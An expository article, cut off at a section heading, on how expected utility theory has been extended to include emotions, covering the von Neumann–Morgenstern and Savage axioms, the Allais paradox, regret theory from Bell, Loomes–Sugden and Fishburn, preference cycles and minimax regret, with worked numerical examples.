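# Expected utility with emotions: regret, disappointment, anxiety and other feelings as terms in the utility function

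## Expected utility and where feelings were left out

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and much of philosophy, of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome of an option has a utility, a number that represents how much the person wants it. The option's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. For example, if a ticket pays 100 or nothing on a coin toss, and its owner gets a utility of 10 from winning 100 and 0 from winning nothing, the ticket's expected utility is 5.

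Feelings about the gamble do not appear in that sum. The ticket's owner may feel hopeful before the toss, or later wish they had spent the money on something else, but the total is still 5. Since about 1980, economists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to include such feelings, either by adding terms for regret, disappointment, anxiety, guilt and other emotions to the utility function or by giving feelings some other place in the theory. Their proposals make sense only to a reader who knows the theory they amend, which two books set out in the 1940s and 1950s.

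### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Early writers on probability ranked gambles by average winnings. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, retells an eighteenth-century counterexample from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A pauper comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of nothing or 20,000 ducats, so its average value is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the pauper would not be a fool to sell it for 9,000, because an extra ducat matters less the more ducats a person has. He proposed that people maximise the average "moral worth" of their wealth, and suggested measuring moral worth by the logarithm of wealth. But he only postulated that people maximise this average, and did not explain why the spread of possible results should not matter too.

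In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from people's preferences, without requiring them to report how strongly they liked anything. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and can choose between a cup of coffee and a fair coin flip that gives her either tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, the step from milk to coffee is larger for her than the step from coffee to tea. If she becomes indifferent when the chance of tea rises to 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1.

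A lottery, in this theory, is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, gives the conditions on preference in their modern form:

- **Ordering.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and the preferences are transitive: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
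- **Continuity.** If p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- **Independence.** For any third lottery r and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r.

Independence is the most important axiom. Suppose a coin will decide whether the tea drinker gets a hot drink or a biscuit. She should still want the drink to be tea, because she will never have the drink and the biscuit together, so neither can spoil or improve the other. The theory also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. Mongin notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's list had no separate independence axiom. Later writers made it explicit.

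The theorem is that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q exactly when p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes. The function is unique up to scale and origin. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else does. Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit is the usual comparison. So it means nothing that one outcome has "twice the utility" of another, but it does mean something that one gap is twice as large as another gap. Anyone applying the theory can also set two utilities at will, say 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for some better one, and every other utility then follows from the person's choices.

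Expected utility theory explains caution about risk only by how a person values the prizes. Someone who prefers 50 for sure to an even chance of 100 has a utility function that flattens as money grows. The theory has no separate term for disliking the gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might get some utility, good or bad, from the mere act of taking a chance. They answered that nobody could state this within their axioms without contradiction, and they thought that including it would require a much more refined psychology than economists had. The economist John Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, also held that the theory disregards the pleasure or displeasure of gambling itself. According to *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, a model with such a term must give up either transitivity or stochastic dominance, the rule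 that shifting probability towards better prizes never makes a lottery worse.

### Savage's states, acts and personal probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as long-run frequencies, but most real decisions come without such probabilities. Savage's 1954 book derives probabilities as well as utilities from choices. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy had independently reached this idea in the 1920s.

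Savage's theory has three ingredients. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to every state. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five eggs wasted |
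| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, extra washing-up | five-egg omelet, extra washing-up |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Savage allowed consequences of any kind, including money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God, and suggested calling them "states of the person". That definition doesn't exclude feelings. But he thought it very important to infer what a person prefers from their decisions, not from their answers to introspective questions.

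Savage would infer which of two events a person thinks more probable from the bet that person chooses. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white one, and will win a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. Both eggs will be exchanged for fresh ones whatever happens, so he has no other stake in the answer. If he picks the brown egg, Savage would conclude that he thinks it is more likely to be good.

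The central condition is the sure-thing principle. A businessman considering a purchase wonders whether the outcome of the coming election matters. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event B, then replacing those shared consequences with other shared ones must not change the preference between the acts, because they differ only inside B.

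A further postulate requires that learning which state holds should not reverse a preference between two consequences. To test it, Savage considered someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. The suit is better if there is water and worse if there is none, which looks like a violation. He answered that the consequences are experiences, such as swimming with friends or sitting on a hot beach with a useless racket, rather than owning a suit or a racket. The ranking of those experiences does not depend on the state. This answer is natural here, but it gives whoever describes the problem a good deal of freedom in deciding what counts as a consequence.

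From seven postulates of this sort Savage proved that the person acts as if maximising

P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …,

where f is the act, f(s) its consequence in state s, and P the person's own probability. The form is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Savage meant the postulates chiefly as a test of consistency for his own decisions, and he readily agreed that people often fail it.

### The Allais choices

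In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles in which many thoughtful people deliberately violate expected utility theory. He used sums of 100 million and 500 million francs. The figures used here, 1 million and 5 million, come from *The Allais paradox*, a textbook passage by the economist Hal Varian. In each gamble, someone draws one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls.

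| | Balls 1–10 | Balls 11–99 | Ball 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe option | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First pair, risky option | 5 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Second pair, safe option | 1 million | nothing | 1 million |
| Second pair, risky option | 5 million | nothing | nothing |

In the second pair "safe" is only a label for the smaller prize with the slightly better odds: an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, against a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Many people take the safe option in the first pair and the risky one in the second. This is the Allais pattern, and no utility function produces it. Preferring the safe option in the first pair means

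u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.89 u(1 million) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(1 million) from both sides:

0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring the risky option in the second pair means

0.10 u(5 million) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1 million) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1 million).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality. The argument doesn't depend on how much the person likes money, so it holds however cautious or greedy they are.

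For a numerical example to use later, let u(0) = 0 and u(1 million) = 1, as the theory allows, and let u(5 million) = 1.15. A person with these utilities is cautious, and would choose 1 million for certain over a gamble on 5 million or nothing unless the chance of winning were at least about 87 per cent.

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | 0.10 × 1.15 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.005 |
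| Second pair | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.10 × 1.15 = 0.115 |

The risky option has the higher expected utility in both pairs, by 0.005 each time. If u(5 million) were below 1.1, the safe option would have the higher expected utility in both. At exactly 1.1, the person would be indifferent in both.

The table of balls shows the conflict with the sure-thing principle. Balls 11 to 99 give the same prize under both options of a pair, so they should not affect the choice, and without them the two pairs are identical. The philosophers of economics Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that this is not quite Allais's own problem. He stated only probabilities, with no balls, so his target is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, a stronger condition. If l is a lottery that pays 5 million with probability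 10/11 and nothing otherwise, each pair offers an 11 per cent chance of facing "1 million or l" and an 89 per cent chance of a prize common to both options, which is 1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence implies that the common prize should not affect the choice. The difference between the two versions matters for some emotional theories. In the urn version the options are state-matched, meaning that one draw settles both, so a person who took the risky option and drew ball 100 knows what the safe one would have paid. If the options are independent, each with its own draw, she does not know what the other would have paid.

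Allais thought a rational person could choose this way. Mongin shows from the records of the 1952 Paris conference on risk that Allais offered the example to argue this point, although economists later treated it mostly as an experimental refutation of expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin separate two reasons he gave for the choices. The first is that certainty is attractive, so a prudent person who is guaranteed a large sum will not exchange it for a gamble with even a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing. The second is that this 1 per cent matters much less when it is added to an 89 per cent chance of getting nothing, as in the second pair, than when it is the only chance of getting nothing, as in the first. Savage at first made the same choices as Allais, then decided that his second choice had been an error.

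Neither reason fits into the formula, because u(0) is the same number wherever it occurs. But winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed million may well feel different from winning nothing on a long shot.

### From pleasure to preference

The founders of the utility idea would have found it odd to leave such feelings out. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who made the term popular in 1789, held that pain and pleasure govern human conduct. Klaus Wälde's *Emotion Research in Economics* (2016) notes that Bentham's list of pains already included disappointment and regret. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The theory of political economy* (1871) that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics". In the chapter *Theory of Pleasure and Pain*, he adopted Bentham's rule that the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, duration, certainty or uncertainty, and nearness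 in time. Jevons had also written in 1866 that an object a person expects to enjoy later has some utility for him now, after allowing for the weakness of anticipation and the uncertainty of the future. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth likewise treated utility as pleasure and social welfare as the greatest possible happiness.

The weak point was measurement, and Jevons himself doubted that anyone could conceive of a unit of pleasure. Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed how to do without one. If all that matters is which of two bundles of goods a person ranks higher, any function that preserves the ranking will do, and the sizes of the numbers mean nothing. According to *The road not taken* (Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden, 2007), neoclassical economics had until then rested on theoretical and experimental psychology. Afterwards economists increasingly treated utility as a summary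 of choices. In the 1940s Paul Samuelson defined preference by what a person buys when she could have afforded something else.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back utilities whose sizes mean something, but not the idea that utility measures pleasure. Their utilities represent how a person trades off chances of different outcomes, and the theorem holds whether or not the numbers correspond to any feeling. Wälde quotes Varian's textbook advice that a utility function "should not be given any psychological interpretation".

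Wälde is not wholly convinced, and he has a point. Somebody who prefers ice cream to bread presumably enjoys it more, so feelings could well lie underneath preferences even if the theory is silent about them. What expected utility excludes is narrower. Feelings may help to fix the utility of an outcome. But as long as outcomes are sums of money, the utility of an outcome cannot vary with the option that the person turned down, or with the other prizes that the same option might have paid, or with how likely the outcome was. Regret, disappointment and anxiety seem to vary in just these ways. (Some later authors separate the utility that people's choices reveal from the utility that they experience, a distinction that belongs with the evidence on how emotion affects choosing.)

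### Feelings before and after the outcome

In *Current Emotion Research in Economics* (2016), Klaus Wälde and the psychologist Agnes Moors sort economic models by when a person feels emotions about a risky choice. Anticipatory emotions occur at the time of the decision, while the outcome is still open, as when a patient dreads the result of a biopsy or a child looks forward to a birthday. Other emotions, such as relief or regret, come once the outcome is known. When the person predicts one of these and takes the prediction into account, it is an anticipated emotion.

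Anticipated regret is a forecast, such as "if I sell and the price doubles, I shall be sorry", and a person can make it without feeling anything at the time. Dread is an anticipatory emotion, a present experience that is real even if the biopsy turns out clear. The two kinds of emotion also need different mathematics. An anticipated emotion belongs to a particular outcome, so a modeller can add it to that outcome's utility and multiply by the probability as before. An anticipatory emotion responds to the whole spread of possibilities at once, since no outcome has happened yet. A patient may have both, dreading the result and also predicting how sorry she will be if she puts off the test.

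In the formula p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), a feeling could enter at several points:

- **The outcomes.** "Nothing" and "nothing, with regret" become two different outcomes. The formula stays as it is and the list of outcomes grows.
- **A comparison across options within one state.** The utility of a result falls if another option would have done better on the same draw. This is the usual model of regret.
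- **A comparison across states within one option.** The utility of a result falls if it is worse than the option had led the person to expect. This is disappointment.
- **The probabilities.** Utility depends directly on how likely the good and bad outcomes are, before anyone knows which will occur, as with hope and anxiety.
- **Other people's beliefs.** A person's utility depends on what someone else expected of her, as in some models of guilt, or on what she believes someone else intended, as with anger.
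- **The act of choosing.** Fear or anger changes how a person weighs the options, or pushes her towards one of them, without being part of what she is trying to obtain. The formula then has no term for it.

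## Regret: utility that depends on the option not chosen

Regret theory makes the utility of a result depend on what the rejected option would have paid in the same state of the world. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced it in the *Economic Journal* in 1982 with a contrast between two losses. A woman who loses 100 pounds to a rise in income tax and a man who loses 100 pounds on a horse are poorer by the same amount, but the man can also tell himself that he should have kept his money.

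Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, mentions two related papers from the same year, one by David Bell of Harvard, also about regret, and one by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Fishburn had been weakening von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and reached almost the same formula without starting from any emotion.

### Bell: money and regret as two attributes

Analysts often describe an outcome by several attributes, such as a job's salary and commute. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that expected utility appears to fail because economists describe the outcomes of gambles by money alone. Someone who ends up with 1,000 after turning down an investment that would have made 5,000 is worse off than someone who ends up with the same amount after making the best choice available.

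So Bell's outcome is a pair (x, y), where x is what the person has and y is what the other option would have given her. Her utility is u(x, y), and she maximises its expected value in the usual way. To say how much a shortfall hurts, Bell used a value function v, which measures the strength of her preferences when no risk is involved. If the step from 0 to 100 matters to her as much as the step from 100 to 250, v makes the two steps equal. The simplest version of the theory is then

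u(x, y) = v(x) + f(v(x) − v(y)),

where f is negative when the other option would have done better.

Bell thought that the theory might improve advice as well as prediction, because a person may knowingly give up some money to avoid regret. His sequel, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, separates two reasons a person might pay to avoid a gamble: extra money matters less to her the more she has, and she fears making the wrong decision.

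### Loomes and Sugden: the regret–rejoicing term

Loomes and Sugden began with choiceless utility, the utility an outcome would give if it simply happened to the person. Let c₁ be the choiceless utility of what option 1 pays in some state, and c₂ that of what option 2 pays in the same state. If she chooses option 1 and that state occurs, her utility is

c₁ + R(c₁ − c₂).

The function R is zero at zero and rises with its argument. When c₁ is below c₂, R is negative and stands for regret. When c₁ is above c₂, it is positive and stands for what Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. Had she chosen option 2, her utility in that state would have been c₂ + R(c₂ − c₁). Subtract this from the first expression and write x for c₁ − c₂:

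Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

This is the net advantage, in that state, of having chosen option 1. Multiply it by the probability of the state, add up over all states, and she chooses option 1 if the total is positive:

p₁Q(c₁ − c₂ in state 1) + p₂Q(c₁ − c₂ in state 2) + … > 0.

The definition implies that Q(−x) = −Q(x), so the advantage of option 1 over option 2 always equals the disadvantage of option 2 against option 1. The formula compares two options without giving either a value of its own, so regret theory in general has no utility functional. This is its largest departure from expected utility.

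Bell's value function and choiceless utility play the same role here, and Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, point out that both appeal to introspection. They avoid this by recovering the function from choices. Suppose a person will win one sum if some event happens and another if it doesn't. The experimenter finds the amount x₁ at which she is indifferent between "x₁ or 11 euros" and "20 euros or 16 euros". Then he finds the x₂ at which she is indifferent between "x₂ or 11 euros" and "x₁ or 16 euros". The increases from 20 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ each exactly make up for getting 11 euros instead of 16, so they must be equal in utility, whatever the shape of Q. Once the experimenter has a series of these equal steps, he can use similar questions to measure Q.

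### Linear and convex Q

Suppose regret and rejoicing are proportional to the difference, so that R(x) = kx. Then Q(x) = (1 + 2k)x, and the sum above is 1 + 2k times the difference between the two expected utilities. However large k is, she chooses as expected utility theory predicts. The same holds if she feels regret in proportion to the shortfall and never rejoices. So a person may feel strong regret, and always anticipate it, without it changing any of her choices.

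Choices change when Q is convex, that is, curves upwards for positive x. One large difference then outweighs several small ones that add up to the same amount. Bleichrodt and colleagues, like most writers on the theory, call this property regret aversion. It means that R bends more sharply on the side of regret than on the side of rejoicing.

Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, has an example with one roll of a die.

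| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Second act | $500 | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 |

Both acts pay each of the six sums with probability 1/6, so their expected utilities are equal. Some people prefer the first act because it pays 100 dollars more on five faces out of six. Others dread rolling a six and missing 500 dollars, so they prefer the second. Take Q(x) = x^1.5 for positive x, with the sign reversed for negative x, and let choiceless utility be money in hundreds of dollars. The first act's five small advantages have a total weight of 5 × 1 = 5. The second act's single advantage has a weight of 5^1.5, about 11.2, so a person with this Q chooses the second act.

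The same Q makes people like long shots. A person who wins a prize with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is indifferent between the gamble and a sure sum when p × Q(prize − sum) = (1 − p) × Q(sum), with all amounts measured in choiceless utility. At even chances the sum is worth half the prize, as in expected utility. At a chance of 1 in 100 it is worth 4.5 per cent of the prize instead of 1 per cent, because she would regret missing the prize far more than losing the sure sum. At 99 in 100 it is worth only 95.5 per cent instead of 99. She will therefore pay more for a lottery ticket, and for insurance against an unlikely loss, than expected utility predicts.

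(The function x^1.5 is convenient rather than exact. If R always rises, the slope of Q is at least 1, and x^1.5 is flatter than that near zero. A person who feels no rejoicing, and regret of 2x^1.5, has Q(x) = x + 2x^1.5. She makes the same choices in the Allais pairs and in the cycle below, with clumsier arithmetic.)

### The Allais choices

Use the same utilities as before, now as choiceless utilities: 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 1.15 for 5 million. In the first Allais pair, the risky option is ahead by 0.15 on ten balls, level on 89, and behind by 1 on the last. Its net advantage is

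0.10 × Q(0.15) − 0.01 × Q(1) = 0.0058 − 0.0100 = −0.0042,

so she takes the safe option. Without regret the risky option was ahead by 0.005. The prospect of drawing ball 100 and knowing that a million had been hers for the asking is enough to reverse the choice.

In the second pair, the answer depends on how the draws work. If the options are independent, each with its own urn, four combinations are possible.

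| Risky option pays | Safe option pays | Probability | Contribution to the risky option's net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | nothing | 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 | 0.089 × Q(1.15) = +0.1098 |
| 5 million | 1 million | 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011 | 0.011 × Q(0.15) = +0.0006 |
| nothing | 1 million | 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.099 | −0.099 × Q(1) = −0.0990 |
| nothing | nothing | 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.801 | 0 |

The total is +0.0114. She takes the risky option, having taken the safe one in the first pair, and this is the Allais pattern.

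Now suppose the options are state-matched, so that one ball settles both. On balls 1 to 10 the risky option is ahead by 0.15, on balls 11 to 99 both options pay nothing, and on ball 100 the risky option is behind by 1. The sum is −0.0042, the same as for the first pair, so she takes the safe option again and the pattern disappears.

Whenever two options pay the same in some state, that state contributes Q(0), which is zero, and it doesn't matter whether the shared prize is nothing or a million. So regret theory obeys the sure-thing principle when it compares two state-matched options, and cannot produce the Allais pattern from the table of balls. With separate draws no such cancelling takes place. The net advantage of the risky option in the second pair is then larger than in the matched version by

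0.089 × [Q(1.15) − Q(1) − Q(0.15)],

where 0.089 is the probability that the risky option wins and the safe one does not. When one ball settles both, anybody who wins 5 million would otherwise have won 1 million, so she has gained only 0.15 by choosing well. With two urns, she would probably have won nothing otherwise. The convex Q gives that large difference extra weight.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, prove that regret can explain the choices between independent lotteries only if the bracket is positive. This condition is also sufficient when combined with the preference for the safe option in the first pair. The theory also allows the pattern to disappear. In one of their examples, choiceless utility is logarithmic, and a person who starts with more than about 21,000 dollars takes the risky option both times. Experimenters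 have reported that the pattern can fail when the prizes are small.

But the explanation works only for independent options. With these, the person never learns what the other option would have paid, so it is least clear what there is to regret. The formula averages over everything the other option might have paid, and it is an open question whether anyone's feelings follow that average. Bell's sequel separately treats cases where the person never learns the other result.

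Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan use Savage's cook to show that learning the result matters. A cook who throws the sixth egg away never finds out whether it was good, while one who breaks it and finds it good knows that throwing it away would have been a waste. In their comparison of these two acts, even with a linear Q, the displeasure of wasting a good egg counts half as much as in the ordinary expected-utility sum.

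### Fishburn: a utility function for pairs of lotteries

Fishburn's theory concerns lotteries, not acts and states. He dropped both transitivity and independence, and kept three conditions:

- **Continuity.** This is the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.
- **Convexity.** If p is better than both q and r, it is better than any mixture of them. Likewise if p is worse than both, or exactly as good as both.
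- **Symmetry.** Suppose p is better than q, q than r and p than r, and q is exactly as good as an even mixture of p and r. Then a mixture of p and r in the proportions λ and 1 − λ is exactly as good as an even mixture of p and q if and only if a mixture of r and p in those same proportions is exactly as good as an even mixture of r and q. If q lies halfway between p and r, in other words, p and r can change places.

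The theorem is that preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function φ of two lotteries such that p is better than q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0. This function is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and it is linear in each lottery separately. For outcomes x of p and y of q it follows that

φ(p, q) = the sum of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y) over all pairs of outcomes.

This is the calculation in the four-row Allais table, with φ(x, y) in place of Q(c(x) − c(y)). Fishburn credits the French mathematician Germain Kreweras with proposing the formula in 1961. It reduces to expected utility exactly when φ(p, q) + φ(q, r) + φ(r, p) = 0 for every three lotteries p, q and r, because φ(p, q) then equals u(p) − u(q).

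Fishburn's theory ignores states, so it treats the two acts in the die example as the same lottery and implies that a person is indifferent between them. Loomes and Sugden's theory does not imply this. Later papers extended Fishburn's theory to take states into account. Fishburn and LaValle's *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1987) applies φ state by state and weights the results by the person's own probabilities. Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives the same kind of representation from a modified version of Savage's axioms. It weakens the requirement that preferences form an ordering and adds the principle behind the businessman's reasoning about the election as an axiom.

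Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, moved the same way and no longer needed choiceless utility. Their general theory has a function Ψ(x, y) for the net advantage of getting x where the other option pays y. It rises with x, it changes sign when x and y change places, and for any three outcomes x > y > z it satisfies

Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z),

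which is what convexity of Q becomes when there is no Q.

Regret theory can produce the Allais pattern without giving up transitivity, as long as the lotteries are independent. Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, shows that if preferences never run in a circle, and no lottery is exactly as good as every other one, Fishburn's theory becomes weighted utility, which again gives each lottery its own number, the ratio u(p)/w(p). Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan find that a regret theory built on utility differences is transitive over independent lotteries only for one family of functions, Q(x) proportional to a^x − a^(−x). One member of this family, e^(2x) − e^(−2x), gives the Allais pattern with the utilities used above.

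Choices that fit the formula need not be caused by regret. Herweg and Müller (2019) prove in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory* that salience theory is a special case of regret theory. Salience theory, proposed in 2012, assumes that people attend most to the states where the payoffs stand out, and it does not require them to feel regret. A convex Q could therefore reflect either regret or attention.

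### A preference cycle

When the options are state-matched, a convex Q can make a person's preferences cyclic. For example, suppose three states have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and choiceless utility is x^0.8, so that payoffs of 4, 8 and 18 have utilities of 3.03, 5.28 and 10.10.

| | State 1 (0.3) | State 2 (0.3) | State 3 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely bet | 8 | 8 | 0 |
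| Sure sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With Q(x) = x^1.5, the three comparisons come out as follows.

- **Likely bet against long shot.** The likely bet is ahead by 5.28 in state 2 and behind by 4.82 in state 1. Its net advantage is 0.3 × 12.13 − 0.3 × 10.58 = +0.46, so she prefers the likely bet.
- **Sure sum against likely bet.** The sure sum is ahead by 3.03 in state 3 and behind by 2.25 in the other two. Its net advantage is 0.4 × 5.28 − 0.6 × 3.37 = +0.09, so she prefers the sure sum.
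- **Long shot against sure sum.** The long shot is ahead by 7.07 in state 1 and behind by 3.03 elsewhere. Its net advantage is 0.3 × 18.78 − 0.7 × 5.28 = +1.94, so she prefers the long shot.

She prefers the sure sum to the likely bet, the likely bet to the long shot, and the long shot to the sure sum. Expected utility could not produce this cycle, because it gives each option a single number (here 3.03 for the sure sum, 3.17 for the likely bet and 3.03 for the long shot). In regret theory, an option's value depends on the alternative. If she takes the sure 4 over the long shot, she risks great regret at missing the prize of 18. If she takes the likely bet instead, missing that prize would cause less regret, while choosing the long shot over the likely bet would risk large regret in state 2.

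Psychologists had found a similar pattern, known as preference reversal, in the laboratory more than a decade earlier. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a big one, but ask a higher price for the second bet when they own it. In Fishburn's example, a person chooses a 90 per cent chance of 30 dollars over a 30 per cent chance of 100 dollars, but would sell the first bet for 25 dollars and the second for no less than 27.

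The person in the table does the same. Her lowest selling price for a bet is the sure sum she finds exactly as good. She prefers the long shot to a sure 4, so her price for it is above 4 (5.06, by the formula). She prefers a sure 4 to the likely bet, so her price for that bet is below 4 (3.94). Yet when she chooses between the bets, she takes the likely one. Regret theory can therefore explain a preference reversal without assuming a mistake about prices. People compare a bet with money when they price it and with another bet when they choose, and the two comparisons can give different rankings.

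Whether real reversals come from regret is a matter for experiment, and other explanations compete with this one.

### More than two options

If a person's preferences are cyclic, a theory that only compares pairs does not predict what she will choose when all three options are available. Loomes and Sugden (1987) proposed a generalisation for larger sets of options, and argued that under it such a person would neither switch between options forever nor trade until she was bankrupt.

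Most economists now use a simpler rule by the economist John Quiggin. As Gollier (2016), in *Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks*, explains, Quiggin assumed in 1994 that an option should make no difference if some other option does at least as well in every state. Regret can then depend only on the best payment available in each state. If x is what she gets and y is the best that she could have got, her utility is U(x, y), and the usual form is

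U(x, y) = u(x) − R(u(y) − u(x)).

R is now a penalty, so it has a positive sign, and rejoicing has dropped out, since nobody can do better than the best.

We can apply this to the three bets, with a penalty of 2x^1.5 as in the parenthesis above. The best payments in the three states are 18, 8 and 4.

| | Expected choiceless utility | Expected regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 3.03 | 11.50 | −8.47 |
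| Likely bet | 3.17 | 10.57 | −7.40 |
| Sure sum | 3.03 | 13.29 | −10.26 |

The rule gives a definite answer, the likely bet. But if the long shot is removed, the best payments become 8, 8 and 4. The totals are then −1.06 for the likely bet and −1.01 for the sure sum, so she switches to the sure sum. Her choice between these two depends on whether the long shot is available, even though she would not choose it.

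Her best total is also far higher with two options than with three. In 2008 the economist Todd Sarver defined regret aversion by this effect: adding an option that the person would rank lower if it stood alone never makes her better off and may make her worse off. In the formula, U falls as y rises. Such a person would rather have a shorter menu if it still contains the option she wants. Gollier notes that this could justify regulations that limit the choices offered to consumers.

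Gollier uses a fair coin to separate dislike of regret from dislike of risky regret. One lottery pays 0 on heads and 1 on tails. In one menu, the best alternatives would have paid 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so a person holding the lottery is certain to miss out by 1. In another menu, they would have paid 2 on heads and 1 on tails, so she misses out by 2 or by nothing. Her winnings have the same probabilities in both menus, as do the best forgone payments, and only their pairing differs. A person averse to the risk of regret prefers the first menu. Mathematically, an extra unit of money is worth more to her in states where she could have had more.

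This kind of aversion also favours long shots. Suppose a one-dollar ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a million dollars. Someone who buys it will almost certainly regret losing one dollar, while someone who refuses it has a one-in-a-million chance of regretting a missed gain of 999,999 dollars. The average regret is the same, but buying the ticket avoids the large regret.

In 1951, Savage introduced regret to economics in a rule for choosing without probabilities. The minimax regret rule is to find the largest regret each option could bring in any state, and to choose the option for which this is smallest. Among the three bets, the largest regrets in choiceless utility are 5.28 for the long shot, 4.82 for the likely bet and 7.07 for the sure sum, so the rule picks the likely bet. Applied to pairs, it gives the same cycle as regret theory, with the likely bet chosen over the long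 shot (4.82 against 5.28), the sure sum over the likely bet (2.25 against 3.03), and the long shot over the sure sum (3.03 against 7.07).

The two rules agree because, as the exponent in Q(x) = x^1.5 grows without limit, the largest difference outweighs all the others, however unlikely it is. Gollier therefore describes minimax regret as the case of infinite aversion to the risk of regret. Probabilities then stop mattering. If the chance of state 1 fell to one in a million, minimax regret would still pick the long shot over the sure 4. The rule also doesn't require any feeling. "Regret" here can simply mean the distance between a result and the best one available, and a statistician may want to keep that distance small without expecting to be sorry.

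The economist Takashi Hayashi combined the two approaches in 2008, with axioms that allow both regret aversion and judgements about which states are likelier. In one special case, the person weighs regrets by a single set of probabilities. In another, she is unsure which of several sets is right, and chooses the option whose largest expected regret across those sets is smallest. Savage's rule is the extreme case in which she rules out no probabilities.

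## Disappointment: utility that depends on what was expected

Regret theory explains the Allais choices only when the options are independent. Disappointment has no such limit, because it doesn't require a second option. Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, points out that someone who wins 10,000 dollars as the top prize of a lottery may be much happier than someone who wins it as the lowest prize. In another of Bell's examples, an employee who receives a bonus of 5,000 dollars is delighted if she expected nothing and disappointed if she expected 10,000.

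Regret and disappointment also feel different. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, asked people to recall an experience of one or the other. Those who recalled regret thought more about their own mistake, while those who recalled disappointment felt more powerless.

A model of disappointment needs a benchmark, meaning the expectation against which the person judges what she gets. The main difference between the models is how they set it. None of the models below lets her pick it freely, since she would then do best to expect the worst. (Models that do let people choose their expectations also give them some pleasure from hoping.)

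### Bell: the average prize as benchmark

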